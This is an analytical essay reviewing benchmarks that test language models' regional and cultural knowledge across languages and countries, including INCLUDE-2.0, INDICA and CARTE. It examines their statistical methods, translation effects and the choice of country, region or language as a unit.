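A model that answers correctly only in English seems to have the fact but process the original language poorly. If it answers correctly only in the original language, it may retrieve the fact more easily in the language of the sources, or the translation may have changed the question's meaning. A model that fails in both languages probably lacks the fact, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

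Lucky guesses make these results harder to interpret, especially for weak models. Llama 3.1-8B answered 13% of the questions correctly only in the original language, but a program that guessed at random would do so on 19%, so those answers are little evidence of hidden local knowledge.

For each model and language, Romanou and colleagues looked at the questions answered correctly in only one version and tested whether that version was more often English or the original language. The four commercial models did clearly better in one version in 210 of 355 model-language combinations, and in 208 of those the better version was the original. The open-weight models did clearly better in one version in 855 of 1,800 combinations, and in 674 of those it was English. So the strongest models usually do better on local questions in the local language, while weaker ones more often do better in English.

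### Questions that nearly all models miss

Models seem to lack some facts whatever the language of the question. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either version. They counted only anchored and embedded questions, because a model that gets a question about local law wrong may have learned that law but applied another country's instead.

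About 13.6% of these questions met the definition, but the share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria, each based on thousands of questions. Among Arabic-speaking countries, it was 37.5% for Qatar and 19.5% for Egypt. The Qatari figure comes from only 259 questions, and the exams differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Romanou and colleagues treat such questions as the most plausible cases of missing knowledge. But a model guessing among four options should be right a quarter of the time, and on most of the Qatari questions in this group, the models did significantly worse than that. Perhaps the models had learned the same false information, the wrong option looked more plausible, or the answer key was wrong. The Galician results also give some reason to suspect the data, because no model got more than 31.7% of the 350 questions right even though Galician is closely related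 to Portuguese.

The definition also depends on which models were tested. If all four commercial models answered a question correctly but only one of the other 19 did, the success rate would be 5 out of 23, or 22%. The question would count as one that models can't answer, even though the best ones could.

### Subtracting general trouble with the language

Region-agnostic questions help to explain why a model may give a local fact in English and fail to give it in the original language. They serve as a control for general difficulty with the language. Romanou and colleagues calculated

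Δ = D_regional − D_agnostic,

where D is the share of questions a model gets wrong in the original language out of those it gets right in English. For Llama 3.1-8B, D was 57.5% for questions that involve a region and 54.2% for region-agnostic ones, so Δ was 3.3 points. Nearly all of the loss also occurred on questions that need no local knowledge.

Across the models, Δ ranged from −1.5 to 5.8 points. So when a model gets a local fact right in English but wrong in the original language, the main cause seems to be general difficulty with the language. Jain and Chopra found a similar weakness in longer answers, which were worse in languages with little training text. A bigger model may not solve this. Larger open-weight models answered more region-agnostic questions correctly, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original languages narrowed.

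Guessing could explain even the largest Δ, Qwen 3-32B's 5.8 points. In English, the model answered 71.6% of the region-agnostic questions and 56.6% of the regional ones correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 13% of its correct region-agnostic answers were lucky, compared with 26% of its correct regional ones. Three-quarters of those lucky guesses would fail the second time, which alone would make Δ about 9 points. That is more than the measured value, so there may be no extra loss of regional knowledge.

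The subtraction also works only if both types of question are equally hard to read. A question about a poem or a court procedure may require better Hausa than an equation does, in which case subtracting the result for equations would remove too little of the effect of weak Hausa.

### The best model varies by language

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average in-language accuracy, at 79.7%, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant. In Turkish, for example, GPT-5.5 led by 94.8% to 94.3%, a gap few users would notice. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, the small Gemma 3-4B came first with 27% and Gemini got 23%, so both were close to guessing. Gemma 3-12B had a larger lead in Maithili, spoken in India, with 47% to Gemini's 37%.

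The models ranked in a fairly stable order across languages, with an average correlation of 0.86 between each language's ranking and the overall ranking. The figure of 36 therefore makes the rankings sound less consistent than they are, though a developer choosing a model for one language should still check that language's results.

### Where asking in Spanish helps

Romanou and colleagues also looked for differences between countries that share a language. They couldn't simply compare accuracy, because Bolivia's exams may be harder than Cuba's. Instead they calculated how much each country's questions gained from being in Spanish:

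A = accuracy in Spanish − accuracy in English.

They then subtracted the average of A for all the Spanish-speaking countries from each country's A. A positive result means asking in Spanish helps more for that country than for Spanish-speaking countries on average. The analysis leaves out region-agnostic questions and averages the results of 22 models.

The gap between models' accuracy in Spanish and in English is quite different from how much they know about a country. Suppose models answer 40% of the questions about country X correctly in Spanish and 30% in English, while for country Y they answer 90% and 89% correctly. The gap is ten points for X and only one point for Y, yet the models answer far more of the questions about Y correctly.

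The average advantage of Spanish was just 0.2 points. These are the countries that clearly differed from it:

| Country | Questions | Spanish minus English | Difference from average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 106 | +2.3 | +2.2 | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| Cuba | 380 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Bolivia | 834 | +1.1 | +0.9 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Uruguay | 85 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
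| Panama | 40 | −4.4 | −4.6 | −7.0 to −2.0 |

With 16 countries in the comparison, we would expect about one to fall outside its interval by chance. Five did, so some of the differences are probably real. But Cuba, Bolivia and Uruguay were only just outside theirs. The result for Panama is based on 40 questions, so a few bad translations could have changed it considerably. Mexico, Spain and Chile were close to the average.

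Results also varied within other languages. Asking in Arabic helped slightly more than average for Egypt and Jordan, and less for Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Asking in Chinese raised scores by 3.6 points on questions from Mainland China but lowered them by 1.2 points on those from Hong Kong. This is good evidence that the effect of switching languages can differ between places that share a language, but it doesn't show why, because the exams cover different subjects and some may translate better than others.

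### What could distort the results

Any INCLUDE-2.0 result that depends on English also depends on GPT-5.5's translations, which people didn't fully check. Gemini's scores on region-agnostic questions are a sign of problems with those translations. It got 81.1% right in the original languages and 75.5% in English, although a fact of physics shouldn't be harder in English. The benchmark's largest subject is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Persian grammar may make little sense after translation.

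GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into types and was one of the models tested. It came first on the English versions, with 71.3% to Gemini's 71.2%. If it does slightly better on questions in its own phrasing, that could have put it first.

All the questions are multiple choice, so a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the answer, and the scores are weak evidence of how well it would explain a local custom. The number of models also ranges from 22 to 24 across the analyses, partly because one model sometimes appears twice, with and without extended reasoning. This probably has little effect on the averages, but it makes the analyses harder to compare.

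### The Masked Advantage

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used a similar subtraction to test whether a local language helps a model retrieve local facts. They tested 79 models in 13 languages besides English. Each language had 2,058 culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU and between 73 and 1,000 culture-specific ones, mostly from local exams. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and the researchers kept only the translations that native speakers rated as good.

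To put easy and hard questions on one scale, Zhang and colleagues used the Rasch model, which testing agencies also use for exams:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability, estimated separately for each language and type of question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers then calculated three gaps:

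LocalGap = θ(specific, local language) − θ(specific, English)

GlobalGap = θ(agnostic, local language) − θ(agnostic, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap averaged −0.79, enough to lower a model's accuracy from 70% in English to about 51% in the local language. The LocalGap averaged +0.48 for Chinese but −0.27 for Telugu and Nepali, which have far less text online. On that evidence alone, someone might conclude that English is the better language for asking about Nepal.

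But the models were so much weaker in Telugu and Nepali overall, with a GlobalGap of −1.22, that they did better than expected on local questions. The KnowledgeGap was −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages usually give better access to local knowledge, and that the models' weak command of those languages hides this advantage.

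This seems to contradict INCLUDE-2.0, where Δ was positive for most open-weight models. A positive Δ means that a model loses more regional facts than other facts when the questions switch from English to another language, whereas a positive KnowledgeGap means that the local language helps. But Δ counts only questions that a model gets right in English, while the KnowledgeGap also counts those it gets right only in the original language.

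Applying the second kind of subtraction to INCLUDE-2.0's published accuracies resolves most of the conflict. Qwen 3-32B scored lower in the original languages than in English, by 3.0 points on regional questions and 7.3 points on region-agnostic ones. The difference is 4.3 points in favour of the original languages. All 23 models show a difference in the same direction, ranging from 3.0 to 8.3 points.

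This agreement is useful because translation could have created some of the result in *The Masked Advantage*. Its Global-MMLU questions were translated from English into the local languages, while its culture-specific questions were translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the GlobalGap and raises the LocalGap, and both changes increase the KnowledgeGap. Models may also have seen the original English questions in training, since MMLU has been public for years. INCLUDE-2.0 avoids much of this problem by translating both types of question into English. Translation could still do more damage to a question about a local dish than to one about algebra, so neither study fully rules out an effect of translation.

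A large KnowledgeGap also doesn't mean that a model knows much about a place, because, like the Spanish advantage, it compares the model with itself in another language. A model could answer very few questions about Nepal correctly and still do relatively better in Nepali. Zhang and colleagues give each language a single score, so their results can't show whether Arabic helps as much with questions about Morocco as with questions about Jordan.

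Five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all came closer to their English level on culture-agnostic questions than general models did in the same languages. The KnowledgeGap was larger than usual for the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Extra training in a language therefore seems to improve a model's command of it more reliably than its access to local knowledge.

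### Does asking in Arabic produce Saudi answers?

Questions about values have no right answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in a particular country. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave 24 questions from a values survey to TypeSafe's model JEV, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They had it answer in English and Arabic as various Saudis, as matching Americans, and with no description of the respondent.

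The survey produces scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. The researchers' benchmark was the difference between the scores that the psychologist Geert Hofstede and his successors published for Saudi Arabia and the United States.

If Arabic were a good proxy for Saudi culture, switching the questions from English to Arabic should have moved JEV's answers from those it gives as an American towards those it gives as a Saudi. When JEV wasn't told who was answering, its answers shifted this way on only one of the six dimensions in the main version of the experiment, and on three or four in other versions. Chance alone would produce three on average. On a scale from 0 (JEV's typical answer as an American) to 1 (its typical answer as a Saudi), its default was 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

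Telling JEV that the respondent was Saudi had a much larger effect. To measure it, Asseri and Asseri treated the differences on the six dimensions as a list of numbers, *d* for JEV and *h* for Hofstede, and calculated

share = (d · h) / (h · h),

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. A share of 100% means that JEV moved as far as Hofstede's scores differ, in the same overall direction. The share was 87% in English and only 62% in Arabic.

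A high share can hide errors in individual dimensions. JEV's Saudi answers showed less long-term orientation than its American ones, while Hofstede's scores show more for Saudi Arabia than for the United States. With all such errors included, JEV missed the published difference by about 60% of its size in both languages.

The researchers then mixed the languages, for example by giving Arabic instructions with English questions. Arabic questions lowered the share by 29.5 points, compared with 3.9 for Arabic instructions. The wording of particular questions may explain the larger drop. When asked in English whether people should ever break an organisation's rules, JEV's Saudis were stricter than its Americans, but in Arabic the two groups answered alike.

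JEV was trained mainly on English, and Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so another model or wording might give different results. Hofstede's scores also come from different periods and samples, so they are only a rough guide to what Saudis think now. But in this experiment, switching to Arabic clearly didn't shift the model's answers toward Saudi views. Even if it had, the shift couldn't have been specifically Saudi, because Egyptians and Moroccans would read the same standard Arabic.

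Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models and found that naming a culture in the prompt brought their answers closer to those of people from that culture than switching to the local language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. However, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* reports that naming a country often changed the answers of four newer models substantially, but not always towards those of people in that country.

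Etiquette can be an exception. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested models on *taarof*, a Persian code of politeness in which, for example, a guest may refuse an offer before accepting it. Switching the prompts from English to Persian raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's by 33.1 points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to these larger models. Persian conversations probably contain many examples of *taarof*, so the language itself may cue the right behaviour, whereas a survey question about long-term orientation contains no such cue.

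### Tracing a model's internal paths

A model's answers can't show whether it handles two countries the same way internally. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 50 questions from BLEnD. They asked about China and the six countries in BLEnD's same-language pairs. They translated every question into each country's language or variety and rewrote it as an unfinished statement, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is".

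As the model completed a statement, the researchers used a tool called a transcoder to break its internal activity into features, which are patterns that people can try to interpret. They then drew a network of the features that contributed to the answer, with a weight for each connection. To compare two networks, they used a weighted version of the Jaccard coefficient:

J = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ)

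Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of connection *i* in the two networks, and a missing connection has a weight of zero. Identical networks score 1. If two networks share half their weight and have the other half on different connections, they score 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33.

Changing the language reduced the overlap far more than changing the country. Asking about the same country in English and Spanish gave an overlap of only 0.02 to 0.03. Asking in American English about the United States and the United Kingdom gave 0.56, and asking in the Spanish of Spain about Spain and Mexico gave 0.60. Cho and colleagues conclude that how the model stores and uses cultural knowledge depends heavily on language.

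The two Koreas were an exception. Their overlap was just 0.10 when the questions were in South Korean, compared with 0.44 in American English. The researchers suggest that the countries' unusual political situation shows up inside the model, but say the cause is unclear.

The length of the countries' names may be a simpler explanation. In English, South Korea, North Korea, "the US" and "the UK" have two words each, while Spain, Mexico and China have one. Pairs of countries with names of the same length had an overlap of at least 0.30, and all other pairs had at most 0.19. In South Korean, North Korea's network overlapped more with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and China (0.35 to 0.38) than with South Korea's. The names of the first four countries have two syllables each in Korean, while South Korea's formal name has four. The measure may therefore reflect how the model divides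 a sentence into pieces as well as what it knows about a country.

Name length doesn't explain all of the overlap. Among the English names, the United States and the United Kingdom still overlapped more than other two-word pairs, and Spain and Mexico more than other one-word pairs. This could be because the model uses similar information for countries that share a language, or because the names in each pair appear in similar texts.

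Overlap can show that a model processes two sentences in similar ways, but not whether its answers are right, and Cho and colleagues don't report accuracy. A model could process statements about street food in Spain and Mexico almost identically and still correctly answer churros for Spain and tacos for Mexico, or it could answer churros for both. Low overlap between English and Spanish doesn't mean that the model stores facts about Mexico separately for each language, since different words will activate different features at the start.

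Like *RegioZH*'s measurements of attention, these are correlations. Cho and colleagues suggest intervening in the network to learn which features affect its answers. For example, a researcher could switch off the features that are active only for Mexico and see whether the model stops outputting "tacos" while its answers about Spain stay the same.

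## Is country a better unit than language?

BLEnD accepts tacos as a Mexican street food and churros as a Spanish one, so it can expose a model that treats the two countries as the same. But like most tests that sort questions by country, it has only one answer key for each. That works for Mexico if Mexicans mostly share the same answers, but in a country as varied as India, a country label may hide differences just as a language label does.

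### Five regions of India

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested this with a benchmark called INDICA, which divides India into North, South, East, West and Central regions. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit five people from each region who had lived there for most of their lives. All 25 answered the same 611 questions in English, such as what people usually give new parents and which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations.

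A region got an official answer to a question if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o assessed each case first, and two researchers then checked it. 515 questions had an answer in at least one region, which produced 1,630 region-specific question-answer pairs.

Only 132 questions had answers from all five regions, and the answers matched on 52 of them (39.4%). For example, people in the South named *jallikattu*, a contest with bulls, as a harvest festival game, while people in Central India named kite flying. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional.

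The 39.4% figure depends on how strictly one defines agreement. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to the question about fabrics. In an appendix with slightly different totals, GPT-4o classified all five regions as agreeing on 75 of 106 questions, but the researchers rejected 26 of those. Pairs of regions agreed more often than all five did. Even the South and the East, the least similar pair, gave the same answer to 60% of the questions that both had an answer to.

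People within a region often disagreed too. Across 611 questions and five regions, participants agreed on a regional answer in only 53% of the 3,055 possible cases.

Panels of five can also create regional differences by chance. Suppose that half the people in a region give new parents jewellery and the other half give clothes. The probability that at least four out of five people name the same gift is

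2 × [5 × (1/2)⁵ + (1/2)⁵] = 0.375.

A region with no typical gift would still get an official answer more than a third of the time. If two such regions both got one, their answers would differ half the time, even though the regions were identical. A second panel from each region would show how often this happens, but INDICA has only one per region. The contrast between *jallikattu* and kite flying is well known, but some of the other differences may be due to who happened to take part.

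### Strict marking and low scores

Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models the questions, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They named the region each time and asked for a one-sentence answer. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct.

Unusually strict marking may have made the models look more ignorant than they are. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight models, compared each answer with the official one. It was instructed to give only half a mark to an answer with extra details, even true ones. For example, the official answer to what ornaments men in Central India wear every day is rings. Qwen3 answered a chain, a wristwatch and sometimes a ring or a thread, and got half a mark.

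Between 61% and 75% of answers got half a mark. Counting those, the models scored 49.5% to 52.6%. The researchers examined 100 of Claude's half-mark answers and found that 89 had the right core but added too much. If those were typical, about 81% of all Claude's answers contained the official one:

14.1% + 0.89 × 75.3% ≈ 81%.

The 14.1% score is too low, but 81% is too high because some of the added details were false. BLEnD accepts any answer that contains one of the recorded answers, so most of Claude's answers would probably have passed under its rule. The low scores are better evidence that models add details than that they know little about Indian regions.

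The models' scores ranged from 49% to 54% across the five regions. This is weak evidence that the models know the regions equally well, because almost any two regions will have similar scores when most answers get half a mark.

A second experiment used questions that did not name a region. Each model answered 79 multiple-choice questions 30 times each, and every question had different answers for at least three regions. The paper's summary reports that Central and North Indian answers came up 30% to 40% more often than expected, but the detailed results vary more. Depending on the model, Central Indian answers came up 25% to 46% more often than expected, and North Indian answers 14% to 32% more often. Answers from western India came up about 27% less often than expected.

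The expected shares assume that a model picks among the options at random, so they ignore differences in population. A model may also prefer an option because it sounds more general. The researchers suggest that the models favour the North and Central regions partly because of Bollywood and the dominance of Hindi in Indian-language text online. Bollywood's studios are in Mumbai, in the West, which weakens the first explanation. These questions named the country, but the models still had to assume a region, much as they assume a country when a question is in Spanish.

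In India, language can also be more specific than country. Tamil points to a much smaller area than "India" does, although Hindi covers several states. INDICA is in English, so it can't show whether asking in Tamil would lead models to give South Indian answers.

### Thirteen regions of France

India's regions differ in language as well as customs. France is a simpler case because nearly everyone there speaks French. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, covering 12 domains from farming to transport. It leaves out overseas regions such as Martinique and Réunion.

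Gemini 3 Flash drafted the questions from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the drafts and judged 89% of them correct, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest using the volunteers' verdicts as a guide. The volunteers later rechecked the 190 questions that more than 90% of the models answered incorrectly and removed 41 of them.

The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. The best, the French model Luciole-23B, averaged 75.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, reached 95.2%, though it may have benefited from questions that an earlier Gemini model had written.

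The regional results cover only the open-weight models, which on average correctly answered 68% of the questions about France as a whole, 64% of those about the Paris region and 52% of those about Centre-Val de Loire, the lowest-scoring region. A single score for France doesn't show the gap of about 12 points between these two regions.

Part of that gap may come from the mix of topics. Demography was one of the hardest topics, and it makes up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire but 5% of those on the Paris region. Without human scores, we also can't tell whether some regions' questions are harder.

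CARTE mostly measures how much models know about each region, which is different from how well they understand its people. For example, a Breton and a Parisian should give the same answer to a question about Brittany's population. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues themselves warn against treating the scores as a measure of cultural sensitivity.

A subset called CARTE-LV tests how people in each region speak, with 220 questions on regional words, grammar and expressions, each set in an everyday situation. Without worked examples, Mistral-Nemo scored highest, at 78.6%, and Luciole-23B scored 77.3%. Models built for French had no consistent advantage over general ones of similar size, so more French text may do little to teach a model how people speak in Lorraine or Provence. The regional scores are very rough because each region has only 11 to 21 questions. Luciole-23B got all 18 Corsican questions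 right but only 8 of the 17 on Centre-Val de Loire.

### The anthropological objection

Dividing a country into regions still assumes that culture follows geographic boundaries. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They hand-picked 20 benchmarks on culture and bias and examined how each treats culture.

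One argument against using country is that states are political creations, shaped by conquest, colonial rule and migration. Class, religion, ethnicity and generation divide people inside a state, while migrants may belong to communities that span several. The benchmark SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere.

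Their table of faults lists six benchmarks that treat countries as cultures and 16 that let a few annotators represent a whole group. The first count is probably too low, since it leaves out NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, and CulturalBench, which also sorts its questions by country.

AlKhamissi and colleagues don't test whether other units would work better. INDICA provides some evidence for their view, and so does the survey research in which people of the same religion resembled each other across borders. But even if countries are poor units for culture in general, they may be the right ones for many benchmark questions.

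### When borders matter

Laws, school systems and public services usually change at a border. The voting age differs between Mexico and Argentina because each country sets its own, and it is the same for Mexicans of every class and religion. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly accept this and would keep the nation as "one layer among many", including for questions about regulation.

INDICA also suggests that shared rules produce shared answers. All five regions gave the same answer to 12 of the 53 questions about traffic and transport, but to only two of the 109 about festivals and rituals. (These counts include questions for which some regions had no official answer, so the percentages are much lower than 39.4%.)

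*EuraGovExam* (2026), a test built from civil-service exams, reports that scores varied more by country or region than by subject. On average, 28 models scored 57% on Taiwan's exams and 35% on Japan's. This is limited evidence that country is the better unit, because the exams differ in difficulty and the models had to read each question from an image. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's exams and 31.3% on Japan's, a gap so large that trouble reading the Japanese pages may explain much of it.

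Even laws can vary within a country. In France, 26 December is a public holiday in Alsace and Moselle but not elsewhere, so it applies in only part of Grand Est, one of the regions in CARTE. In India, the law on marriage and inheritance depends partly on a person's religion.

CARTE's instructions for screening questions contain a useful test for choosing a unit. They tell the judging model to imagine replacing the region in a question with another French region. If the answer would stay the same, the question isn't specific to the region. A benchmark maker could apply the same test to countries, religions and generations, and record only the labels that change the answer:

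| Question | Labels that can change the answer |
|---|---|
| What is seven times eight? | None |
| What is the emergency number? | Country |
| Is 26 December a public holiday? | Country and, in France, district |
| When is Christmas? | Religious community, sometimes country |
| What do people call a bus? | Country, sometimes region |
| What does a bride wear? | Region, religion, class and generation |

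A benchmark organized by country still needs language labels. A question about a bus, for example, needs a language label as well as a place, and in Switzerland or Belgium a language label can separate communities that a country label combines.

### Where to stop dividing

Every extra label makes a benchmark more expensive. INDICA's participants each filled in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or roughly 14 to 46 hours in total. Recruiting five people for each of India's 36 states and territories would require 180 participants. Separate panels for men and women, and for towns and villages, would raise that to 720, before accounting for religion or caste. If the total number of participants or questions stays fixed, each group gets fewer, and its scores become less reliable.

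Finer distinctions are also harder to judge. In *CURE* (2025), three trained annotators rated 400 model responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 on whether a response was specific enough to a subgroup and 0.79 on what it implied.

Some groups, however small, have no single answer to record. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries about situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, such as being expected to take off their shoes at a host's home when they would rather not. People agreed with each other least about situations in their own country, perhaps because they knew more of the exceptions. If so, strong agreement about a group may sometimes mean that the annotators don't know it well.

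One way to check whether a group shares an answer key is cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answers to a test while grading the people who took it. Researchers calculate how closely each person's answers correlate with everyone else's and arrange the results in a square table. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the main patterns of agreement. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a group has one shared culture if

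λ₁ / λ₂ > 3,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues.

Suppose 100 people belong to two camps of 50. Answers have a correlation of 0.5 between people in the same camp and 0.25 between people in different camps. The two eigenvalues are then

λ₁ = 1 + 49 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.25 = 38

λ₂ = 1 + 49 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.25 = 13.

The ratio is 2.9, so the group narrowly fails the test, and a benchmark maker might give each camp its own answer key. Some versions of the method can find several sets of shared answers without predefined camps, so the camps don't have to match regions. A group that passes the test can still disagree on some questions, and five people per region are too few to reveal smaller camps.

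### One answer or a spread of answers

When people disagree, a benchmark can record the most common answer or the share of people who gave each one. Suppose 60% of a region's people would open a gift in front of the giver and 40% would wait. If the key contains only the majority answer, a model that always says "open it" gets full marks. To compare the whole spread, a researcher could use

D = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …,

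where p₁ is the share of people who gave the first answer, q₁ is the share of the model's responses that gave it, and so on. The model that always says "open it" scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while one that matches the 60–40 split scores 0, which is perfect.

Scoring models against a single correct answer can rank them differently from scoring them against the spread of human answers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, uses the first method where annotators agreed and the second where they didn't. Annotators agreed on which content was about Saxony, a German state, and the largest Qwen model tested was best at recognising it. They disagreed on whether content was intolerant, and a much smaller Qwen model came closer to the spread of their opinions. Borah and colleagues also found that models could match the majority's choice without reproducing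 the spread of answers or people's uncertainty. The best correlation with people's uncertainty was only 0.24.

Scoring a model against the majority answer can also make it look worse in countries where people disagree. For *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), five people in each of 12 countries judged whether an AI had behaved badly in short scenarios, for example by stereotyping someone. Models agreed most with the majority in countries where people agreed most with each other. A low score elsewhere may therefore reflect a narrow majority, such as three people against two, rather than the model's ignorance of the country.

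Recording the spread of answers is better for questions about customs and values, but it requires many more people. With five participants, each answer's share can only be a multiple of 20%. Estimating a share to within about ten points takes almost 100 people per group. A project with 500 participants could estimate the spread of answers in five regions or collect rough majority answers from 100 smaller groups, but not both.

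For facts, a reliable source is better than either method. If a fifth of respondents get their country's voting age wrong, their mistakes don't belong in the answer key. Even for customs, someone who wants advice gets little help from a model that picks its answers at random in the right proportions. An answer explaining that most people open a gift straight away but many wait would be more useful.

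### From regional label to stereotype

INDICA's official answer for the South, *jallikattu*, shows how a regional label can become a stereotype. The game is played mainly in Tamil Nadu, but INDICA's South also includes Kerala, Karnataka and several other states and territories. A model that learned the answer under the label "South India" might wrongly predict that a family in Kerala plays it. Recording each participant's state would help to prevent this, and so would labeling the answer as what most of five people said rather than as what South Indians do.

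The way researchers word and choose questions can also exaggerate regional differences. INDICA's participants saw "In your region" before every question, which may have encouraged them to mention what is distinctive about a place instead of what is ordinary. CARTE deliberately favours questions that are specific to one region, so it can't show how much of French life is the same across regions.

Models can also understate differences within a group. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used cultural consensus theory to compare survey answers from people in ten countries with answers from ten models instructed to respond as people from those countries. On religious values and corruption, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed with each other more strongly. That is partly to be expected from so few models, and on some other topics, such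 as happiness, people agreed more strongly than the models did.

Models can also understate differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared GPT-5's estimates of what people in 90 societies consider appropriate with survey results. The estimates varied about half as much between societies as the survey averages did. More local data could help correct this, but with only one recorded answer per region, a model could learn sharper differences between regions and still treat everyone within a region as the same.
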